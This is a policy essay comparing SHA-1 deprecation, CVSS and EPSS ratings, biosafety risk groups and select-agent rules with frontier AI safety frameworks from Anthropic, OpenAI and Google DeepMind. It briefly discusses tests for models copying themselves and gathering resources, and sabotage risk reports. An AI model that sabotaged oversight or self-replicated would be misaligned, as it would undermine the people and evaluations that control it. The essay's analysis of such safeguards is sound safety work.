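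Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force should take about 2^80 calculations. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack about 2,000 times faster, needing fewer than 2^69. The attack was impractical at the time. In 2006, the US standards institute NIST nevertheless told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first real collision in February 2017, after roughly 2^63 calculations.

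Early action made sense because replacing a hash function takes years. Browsers, servers, certificate companies and old devices all have to change. Chrome did not stop trusting public certificates signed with SHA-1 until January 2017, weeks before the collision. If everyone had waited for the collision before starting, signatures would have been open to forgery throughout the transition.

The history of MD5, an older hash function, shows the harm that moving too slowly can do. Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in it in 1996, and Wang and colleagues published collisions in 2004. Some Microsoft systems still accepted MD5 signatures in 2012, when investigators discovered that the spy program Flame had used a collision to pass as Microsoft software.

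Cryptographers also had an unusually good precursor, because they could count the calculations needed to get from the 2005 attack to a real collision, and the price of calculations was falling fairly steadily. In 2012, Jesse Walker of Intel estimated that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Nobody can do the same count for the gap between an AI model that can crash a browser and one that can take it over.

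### What carries over to AI ratings

The difference between Not Defined and Unreported also applies to AI models. A model that has been tested thoroughly without showing a dangerous capability deserves a lower rating than one that nobody has tested thoroughly, even though neither has demonstrated the capability. CVSS requires scorers to record this difference for bugs, and it scores Not Defined as the worst case.

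Evaluators can also rebut the presumption the way engineers do. Chromium drops a bug from its security list because of a specific defence that its tools can check for, and it pays people to defeat that defence. A developer who concludes that a model can't finish an attack could likewise name the step where the model fails and pay outside experts to get the model past it.

The comparison fails because false alarms have different consequences for patches and filters. A company patches a bug once, and the patch protects users for as long as they run the software. A filter on a model disrupts legitimate work every week, and each week of disruption provides only that week's protection. Suppose an unnecessary precaution loses 5 units, once for the patch and every week for the filter. If the danger is real, either precaution avoids a net loss of 10 units a week. Over a year, the patch is worth applying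 if the chance of danger is above about 1% (5 / 525). For the filter, the cut-off is 33% (5 / 15), however long it stays in place. Software teams can tolerate rules that are wrong nine times out of ten, but a developer who did the same with filters could do a lot of damage to legitimate work.

A patch also removes a bug almost permanently for users who install it, whatever tools an attacker has. But restricting a model leaves its ability in place, and another company may release a model with the same ability a few months later.

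Rating by evidence of use is harder to apply to AI. EPSS learns from the thousands of vulnerabilities, out of more than 300,000, that attackers have exploited, and it can recalibrate as new attacks come in. There are perhaps a few dozen leading AI models and very few serious incidents, so nobody could train a similar system to predict which model will cause a catastrophe.

AI has also called the software security precedent into question by speeding up exploit development. XBOW's first Chrome submission took two months, but the exploit chain that won the reward took six days, including the search for bugs. Chromium set its 30- and 60-day targets when an exploit could take most of a year. Mozilla moved Firefox to a faster release cycle in September 2026, partly to get security fixes to users sooner. EPSS may also become less accurate because it learns from past attacks. If AI makes it easy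 to exploit bugs that attackers once thought weren't worth the effort, EPSS scores will be too low until the data includes the new attacks.

Cheaper exploits strengthen the case for presuming that a bug is dangerous, but they weaken one of the arguments for presuming the same of an AI model. The six-day campaign cost about $40,000 in model charges, plus the researchers' time. Most patches cost far less than that, so software companies still have little reason to wait for proof that a bug can be exploited before fixing it. But restricting a leading model for months can easily cost its users more than $40,000. A developer that restricts a model on the presumption that it is dangerous in cyberattacks can therefore often afford to test that presumption during the restriction.

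## How biosafety rules treat agents whose danger is unproven

Laboratories have to choose precautions for a new virus while its danger is still uncertain, because nobody can settle the question by letting it spread among people. A software team, by contrast, can check whether a bug is dangerous by trying the attack on its own computers. Biosafety officials have spent decades writing rules for choosing precautions under this uncertainty.

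### Risk groups and biosafety levels

In the United States, biosafety officials rate the agent (a virus, bacterium or other microbe) separately from the laboratory. An agent's risk group describes how much harm it could do to people. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces the risk groups used by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The table summarises them.

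| Risk group | Disease in people | Vaccines or treatments | Example |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in healthy adults | Not needed | Harmless laboratory bacteria |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Most coronaviruses |
| 3 | Serious or fatal | Sometimes available | The virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak |
| 4 | Serious or fatal | Usually unavailable | Ebola virus |

A laboratory's biosafety level, also numbered from 1 to 4, describes its precautions. At level 4, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and they work in a separate building or an isolated zone. According to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, the levels correlate with the risk groups but are not the same thing. The two numbers usually match, but an experiment that could put a group 2 virus into the air may need more than level 2.

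A university's safety committee can require extra precautions on its own, but it needs NIH's permission to go below the minimum, according to NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*. This makes it easier to correct a rating that is too low than one that is too high.

Officials often have to judge a new agent by its relatives alone. Under US guidance, an agent closely related to one that requires biosafety level 4 is also handled at level 4 until data justify moving it. Relatedness is the proxy, and laboratories can check it without infecting anyone. *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the main US laboratory safety manual, acknowledges that unnecessary precautions add expense and work for little extra safety, but it advises laboratories to consider additional safeguards when they know too little to judge the risk.

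### SARS-CoV-2, from level 3 to level 2

In early 2020, laboratories had to handle huge numbers of samples that might contain a virus discovered only weeks before. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) set different precautions for different tasks. In the 31 March version, staff could do routine diagnostic testing at biosafety level 2 but grow the virus only at level 3, because a culture contains far more live virus than a patient's sample. Wastewater laboratories that concentrated the virus were to use level 2 rooms with controlled airflow and level 3 precautions. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) made a similar distinction between initial processing and work with large amounts of live virus.

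Level 3 laboratories are scarce, so requiring one for every test would have left many hospitals unable to diagnose patients. CDC avoided most of the harm that unnecessary restrictions would have caused by restricting the riskiest activity rather than all work with the virus.

The precautions applied "until more information becomes available". NIH then told safety committees that the virus "best meets the definition of a RG3 agent" and that they should start from risk group 3. With so little data, the instruction on how to treat the virus was much easier to defend than the claim about the virus itself.

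NIH's list puts the viruses that cause SARS and MERS in risk group 3 and every other coronavirus in group 2, so SARS-CoV-2 would have fallen into group 2 by default. That default suited the mild coronaviruses that cause colds, but it was too low for a new virus that was killing people, and NIH had to override it.

Safety requirements for SARS-CoV-2 took years to loosen. In March 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted biosafety level 2 for growing the virus, with higher levels for worrying variants whose properties were unknown, according to CIDRAP's *Coronavirus Vaccines R&D Roadmap*. NIH moved the virus to Risk Group 2 on 20 December 2024, in line with new CDC advice, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The NIH change came more than four and a half years after the March 2020 guidance, which had set no date for a review.

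Before the change, a working group from several agencies examined new information about the virus, immunity in the population, and the available vaccines and treatments. Some of this information improved knowledge of the original danger, but the rest reflected changes in the danger itself. About 5.4% of confirmed US cases reported between January and May 2020 were fatal, while by May 2024 the estimated fatality rate for the variants then in circulation was below 0.5%. Both the virus and the population's immunity had changed. A rating can therefore be right when officials set it and wrong a few years later.

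CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* warns laboratories not to apply the lower rating to other coronaviruses, even members of the same species, and tells those working with new coronaviruses to make their own detailed assessments. Some institutions also kept extra precautions for SARS-CoV-2 itself. UCLA, for example, still requires "BSL-2+" (level 2 with specific additions) for work with the virus in cells.

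### Why WHO moved away from fixed categories

While laboratories were applying the interim rules, WHO was changing its general advice. The fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, bases precautions on an assessment of the particular work. Earlier editions classified agents by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. WHO concluded that this had led people to believe that an agent's risk group directly determined the biosafety level it needed.

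The risk depends on the procedure and the staff's competence as well as the agent. A closed vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory workers until they come into contact with the blood. A much milder virus could infect several people if an untrained worker sprayed it into the air. Under the new edition of WHO's biosafety manual, every laboratory meets a set of core requirements and adds heightened control measures where its risk assessment shows they are needed. WHO reserves maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

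This approach can reduce both kinds of error, because a simple test on a dangerous agent no longer requires the same facilities as a risky experiment on it. It also demands more of the assessor. A laboratory with little experience may not recognise a risk, and one that wants to avoid buying expensive equipment has a reason to underrate the risk of its own work. Fixed categories are cruder, but an inspector can check them quickly.

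US officials are moving partway in the same direction. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards, whereas the current guidelines centre on engineered genetic material. The policy would also remove "red tape" for low-risk research and move the list of risk groups from the guidelines into supporting material. NIH took comments until 19 October.

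### When genetic material counts as the virus

Most US biosafety rules are guidance or conditions attached to funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain agents and toxins. It also applies to privately funded laboratories.

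*HHS select agents and toxins*, a section of the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lists smallpox, Ebola and reconstructed versions of the 1918 pandemic flu. It covers agents with the "potential to pose a severe threat", so officials can list an agent without showing that anyone has misused it. It also covers DNA or RNA that can produce infectious forms of any listed virus, so a laboratory holding such material is subject to the rules even if it has never held the virus itself.

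This rule is an unusually clear case of treating a precursor as the finished danger, for practical reasons. Someone who has material that can produce the virus has little left to do. The only way to prove fully that the material works is to make the virus, so waiting for proof would mean waiting until someone had made what the rule exists to control.

The rule still depends on a real ability, so a fragment of a viral genome that can't produce an infectious virus falls outside this clause. The rules cover genes for listed toxins only if the genes encode the toxic form and a cell or laboratory system can make it from them. In ExploitBench, general primitives were the nearest equivalent to a complete genome, and a crash was closer to a fragment.

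Officials can also add agents to the list before hearing objections. In November 2021, the CDC added SARS-CoV-2 viruses deliberately modified to carry genes that help the original SARS virus cause disease (CDC, 2021). Laboratories then needed approval before making one. The rule took effect on 17 November, and the public could comment until 18 January 2022.

### How a weakened strain gets off the list

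Researchers often use attenuated strains, versions of a microbe that have lost much of their ability to cause disease. These strains stay on the list until someone makes a case for removing them. The applicant sends a written request with scientific evidence, and the health secretary decides whether the strain poses a severe threat. If the secretary decides it does, the applicant can ask for reconsideration but must explain why the decision was wrong. Otherwise, the exclusion takes effect when the applicant is notified, and officials publish it.

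If anyone manipulates the excluded strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the resulting strain is regulated again without officials having to relist it.

The regulation specifies who decides and who has to supply the evidence, but not how much evidence is enough. That leaves room for judgement about very different microbes, though an applicant can't tell from the rule alone whether another year of work would change the decision.

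The same regulation sets conditions for using a proxy to show that a procedure inactivates an agent. A laboratory can drop the controls on a sample once it has inactivated the agent with a validated procedure and confirmed that nothing viable remains. It may validate the procedure on a safer substitute strain if the substitute is known to respond to inactivation in the same way. If strains are known to differ in resistance, the laboratory must also validate the procedure on the more resistant ones.

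The logic applies to any test meant to support a safety claim. Showing that a treatment kills an easy-to-kill strain provides little evidence that it will kill a hardier one. Similarly, a filter that stops clumsy attackers may not stop skilled ones.

### Ferrets as a proxy for people

The best-known argument over a biological proxy concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets.

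Flu researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble ours, but no ethical experiment could show whether the ferret result carried over to people. If it did, the teams had created viruses that might start a pandemic, and their papers could help others do the same. If it didn't, restricting the papers would hold back work on surveillance and vaccines for little benefit.

In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the findings of Kawaoka's and Fouchier's flu papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting about a year. In March 2012, after reviewing revised papers and further information, the board supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

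Some of the new information concerned the ferrets used as a proxy for people. Fouchier explained that those that caught his virus through the air had not died, which made the result less alarming than early accounts had suggested. But no ferret experiment could establish how the virus would behave in people, and six of the experts who had seen the same material still dissented.

### What researchers can reasonably anticipate

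The US government has issued a series of policies on risky pathogen research. The 2024 version called for strict review if researchers "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, so it could require review before anyone had shown that the pathogen was dangerous.

An outcome met this standard if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They didn't have to think it more likely than not, but outcomes that were technically possible and highly unlikely didn't count. For example, experts might think a change to a pandemic flu virus would probably weaken it, but see a real chance that it would help the virus spread. That experiment still needed strict review.

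The accompanying guidance treated some animals as better stand-ins for people than others. Experiments that selected a respiratory pathogen for easier spread between ferrets could require strict review. Worse disease in certain mice engineered to carry a human receptor usually didn't count the same way, because these mice can develop illnesses that people wouldn't.

The policy put no number on "non-trivial". Under the decision rule for weighing a missed danger against a false alarm, a reviewer who reads it as 1% accepts 99 unnecessary reviews to catch one dangerous experiment, while one who reads it as 10% accepts nine. Researchers made the initial assessment themselves, so two careful scientists could reach different answers about the same experiment even if both understood the biology.

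### What replaced the 2024 policy

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* says the 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that required a replacement for the policy and suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives an agent new or stronger properties, such as the ability to infect another species.

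More than a year later, on 20 July 2026, the White House approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the White House released it on 28 July. The policy moves from lists of pathogens to a standard that covers any biological agent. It names seven outcomes, including easier spread, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct agent. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if the research could also seriously harm society.

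Research that only "could potentially" have such an outcome can still get funding, but a new review body must first check that it doesn't fall under the ban. The policy keeps the "non-trivial likelihood" test almost word for word, now as the definition of having "the potential" for an outcome, but it doesn't define "substantial risk". Whether a project can go to review or is barred from government funding therefore depends on a difference between two vague phrases that the policy doesn't explain.

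Researchers must put their own assessment in writing. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the US health department's preparedness office, says that everyone involved must attest that the work is not in a prohibited category. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative assessments each year. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report a prohibited result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

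The policy does not prohibit designing an agent on a computer unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. It does cover a proposal to create the designed agent. As with select agents, the strictest controls begin when somebody has, or plans to make, physical material.

Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. It is unclear whether the agencies met their deadlines. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review process are in place.

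### What critics say the rules cost

The suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter control of dangerous pathogen research, yet the same report quotes him as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to chill all infectious disease research. The penalties make that effect plausible, whether or not it is intended. Researchers can lose years of funding for missing a prohibited result but face no penalty for avoiding a useful experiment,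 so the safest career choice may be to study something else.

The American Society for Microbiology argues that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*CIDRAP's Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Experts quoted by Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) share this concern. The policy allows the development of essential vaccines and treatments, and reviewers can expedite work needed in an emergency, but some of the research that helps in an emergency has to start years earlier.

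Biosafety staff also complained that the 2024 policy lacked clear instructions for writing plans to reduce risk, and they feared that research would move to privately funded laboratories or other countries with weaker oversight. If that happens, the government would restrict harmless research without avoiding the danger.

### Borrowing the rules for AI models

Biosafety officials extend a high rating to an agent's relatives more readily than a low one. A close relative of a level 4 virus starts at level 4, but the lower rating for SARS-CoV-2 doesn't apply to its relatives. AI developers could do the same by keeping a predecessor's strict safeguards on a new model until tests support lighter ones, and by never treating one model's clearance as evidence that its successor is safe. The default would sometimes need correcting, as NIH's standing category for coronaviruses did.

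Whoever wants a lower rating for a weakened strain has to supply the evidence, and a government official judges it. AI developers usually both supply and judge the evidence about their own models. Even a company that accepts the burden of proof in its safety framework can decide for itself when it has met that burden. Separating the two roles would require an outside judge, or at least outside reviewers with enough access to dispute the company's conclusions. The judge would also have to specify what evidence is sufficient, because no developer can test every possible use of a general-purpose model.

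A lower rating also needs conditions that cancel it, such as any change that restores a weakened strain's virulence. For an AI model, these could include further training, publication of the weights or better supporting software. The Naptime project's software greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate without changing the model, so a rating based on the earlier result should have lapsed when that software appeared.

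Interim ratings for AI would have to be reviewed much faster than in biology. An interim rating that lasts more than four years does limited damage when the virus can still be studied afterward, but companies replace leading AI models within months. A developer could set a review date when it imposes a precaution. It could also adapt CDC's distinction between testing samples and growing the virus, by restricting a model's most dangerous uses first and allowing routine work while it gathers evidence.

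## What the frontier safety frameworks require

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each step. It noted that the highest biosafety levels cover microbes that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs described models that nobody had built, so the company had to write rules for dangers it had not seen.

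OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Meta and xAI followed in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly overlaps with these frameworks. Each document must specify what evidence triggers safeguards, who must prove what, how much margin to keep below a threshold, and what to do when the evidence is unclear.

| Text | What triggers safeguards | Who must show what | Margin below the threshold | If the evidence is unclear |
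|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model passes preset "warning sign" tests | After an alarm, Anthropic must show that the test was too cautious | A factor of six in effective compute | Pause training and investigate, unless safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic must justify keeping lighter safeguards | "Sufficiently far", with no number | Act as though the model has passed |
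| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic judges that a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic must publish its reasoning | No number | No general rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test scores and the judgement of company leaders | Staff compile the evidence, and neither conclusion is the default | No number | Test further, and start on safeguards if a crossing looks likely |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Early-warning tests reach an alert threshold | The company assesses how close the model is | Enough to last until the next tests | Test further and prepare a response |
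| Meta, February 2025 | A model gives significant or unique help towards a catastrophe | The company's assessment must find that help | A lower level for significant help | Senior leaders decide |
| xAI, August 2025 | A benchmark score | xAI must keep the score within its limit | None beyond the limit | The score decides |
| EU code, July 2025 | Risk tiers that the developer defines | The developer must justify accepting the risk | Required, with no number | Uncertainty calls for a wider margin |

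### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a safety margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power it would have taken to train a model without any improvement in training methods. Tests were supposed to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Anthropic would run them each time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

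In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one round and has four times as much effective compute by the next. It then reaches the trigger with a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, in effective compute still to go. Training could continue within that margin while testers did their work.

The tests also set a low threshold for a warning. To look for early signs that a model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, Anthropic planned tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. A model that succeeded in only 7% of its tries at each task would have had about an even chance of triggering it.

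A test could raise an alarm even if the model was not dangerous. If Anthropic already had the next level's security measures ready, it could switch them on and keep training. Otherwise it had to pause and find out whether the test had been too conservative. If so, it would write better tests and resume. Chromium treats memory corruption similarly, assuming the worst until an engineer gives a specific reason not to.

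Nobody could tell whether the buffer was really sixfold. To set a test at that distance, evaluators must know how scores rise with compute and which score indicates danger, but they had no dangerous model to calibrate against. In the October 2024 entry of its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Staff could not predict a buffer with confidence using their techniques, so they relied on observation and rough predictions.

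Training compute was also an awkward unit for the margin, because better supporting software can greatly raise a model's scores without extra training, as the Naptime project showed. A margin measured in training compute offers no fixed protection against such gains.

Anthropic dropped the number in version 2.0. It also lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the quarterly schedule had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. But if a dangerous capability appears ten weeks after its precursor, and testing depends on the calendar alone, the chance that no test falls within those ten weeks is 62% with tests every 26 weeks, up from 23% with tests every 13.

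### Acting as though the model had passed

From October 2024, Anthropic could keep a model under lighter safeguards only if it showed that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it couldn't show this, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to adopt the conservative rating and "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

To avoid it, Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to harm and argue that it had left out none that mattered. Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to allow for the tools and training a realistic attacker could use, and to test a version of the model without safety training. Anthropic also had to informally forecast whether further training or better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. It therefore had to demonstrate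 claims close to the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list.

Anthropic's policy still included a safety margin, but expressed it in words rather than as a number. A model had to be unlikely to reach the threshold even with the improvements a moderately resourced group could make in the months after testing, since someone might steal or customise it. Anthropic warned that such improvements are very difficult to estimate.

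Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that there might be a substantial period when its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold, but it could not rule out that they were. It would apply the stronger safeguards during that period. The company took this position in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4.

The duty covered weapons and AI research but not cyberattack, for which Anthropic promised only continuing assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had proved its case. The presumption of danger would do little good unless they were willing to find that the proof fell short.

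The 2025 policy let Anthropic rule out the research thresholds with a precursor test. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic could assume it was well short of automating a researcher's job. By February 2026, ruling out the lower threshold required assessments that Anthropic called more subjective than it would like. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to part of what crossing the threshold would have required.

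### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In a post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had once hoped a crossed threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act too. Instead, its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. They passed most of Anthropic's quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.

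Anthropic could manage the ambiguity internally by applying the safeguards, and it found the burden reasonable. But it admitted that its own uncertainty was a weak reason for anyone else to act. A government that wanted proof of danger would have received evidence only that Anthropic could not rule it out, which is also true of many things that are not dangerous. A competitor that thought the harm smaller, or the safeguards more burdensome, could decline to follow Anthropic despite seeing the same results.

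The presumption also becomes more burdensome at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a higher threshold, the model might have needed safeguards that no company could build alone. An ambiguous test result could then have forced Anthropic to stop development while its competitors continued.

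Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not commit Anthropic to meeting that standard alone. The requirement to publish is firmer. Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report with its view on whether models have crossed the thresholds and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk.

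Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and the company cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with models that capable have strong protections and Anthropic's own are worse.

The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, says the old commitments were never as binding as they looked, because Anthropic could always revise them. That is true, but revising a rule in public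 is harder than reaching a convenient judgement under a rule that leaves room for one.

### The thresholds in version 3.4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks.

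Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Under the 2025 policy, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, even if only by substantially speeding up existing work. Version 3.0 referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes.

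Since version 3.3, a model crosses the threshold only if it can functionally substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier. A well-funded team using the model must be able to take a novel weapon from design to deployment, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also have the potential for consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

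ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording could alter a model's rating. If a model halved the time a state programme needs, but the programme still couldn't succeed without a leading specialist, the model would probably have crossed the 2025 threshold. It would not cross the new one, which is much closer to an end-to-end standard. Anthropic was applying the new wording when it concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 could not replace such specialists.

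If a model crossed the threshold, less would change than the threshold's severity suggests. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends much stricter measures for the industry, including security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

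The research threshold has also moved from a precursor towards an outcome. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible main reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

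Version 3.4 adds that a steady rate of progress does not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting this part of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

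OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and carry out the full process of making one without human help. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a stricter standard.

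OpenAI accepts either a leading or a lagging indicator that a model has reached its Critical threshold for self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited for the lagging indicator, it would declare the threshold crossed only after months of accelerated progress.

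OpenAI starts its assessment with automated proxy tests and decides in advance what score on each suggests that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results. If the scores are low, it may decide that nothing more is necessary. If they are high, it can declare the threshold crossed or ask for deeper evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation.

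OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use. That is the right way to read a failed test, but OpenAI doesn't quantify the gap, so the group has to decide each time how far the model's true ability might be above the measured result.

The framework does not require OpenAI to treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold. Its closest provision commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. OpenAI has often been more cautious than this requires. By December 2025, it was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It also imposed its strictest security on Astra while it still could not rule out Critical. The framework does not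 require these precautions, so OpenAI can drop them without violating it.

OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision on 18 August, 11 days after the company decided that Astra might be at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way.

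### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Below each level, the company sets an alert threshold on a group of early-warning tests, and it starts preparing when a model reaches that threshold. The alert is meant to come early enough that the model won't reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

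After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan. For example, Google's 2025 reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro say the model reached the alert threshold for the first cyber level. At the time, a model reached that level if it cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google judged that the model had not reached the level but that a revised version might within months. It decided to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

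A false alarm at this stage takes up staff time but does not block legitimate work, so it makes sense to act on a smaller probability of danger. Suppose preparing early avoids a loss of 500 units if the model is dangerous and wastes 5 if it isn't. Preparation is then worthwhile above a 1% chance of danger. A filter that avoids the same loss but loses users 50 units if the model isn't dangerous is worthwhile only above 9%.

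Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also passed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical capability level. If every new model sets off the same alert, the alert becomes less informative, and the company needs harder tests to find out which models are close to that level. An alert also helps only if it leaves time to act before the danger arrives.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and Anthropic considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its 2025 commitments. The same evidence of manipulation could therefore require a response under Google DeepMind's framework but fall outside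 the other two.

### Unique help and benchmark scores

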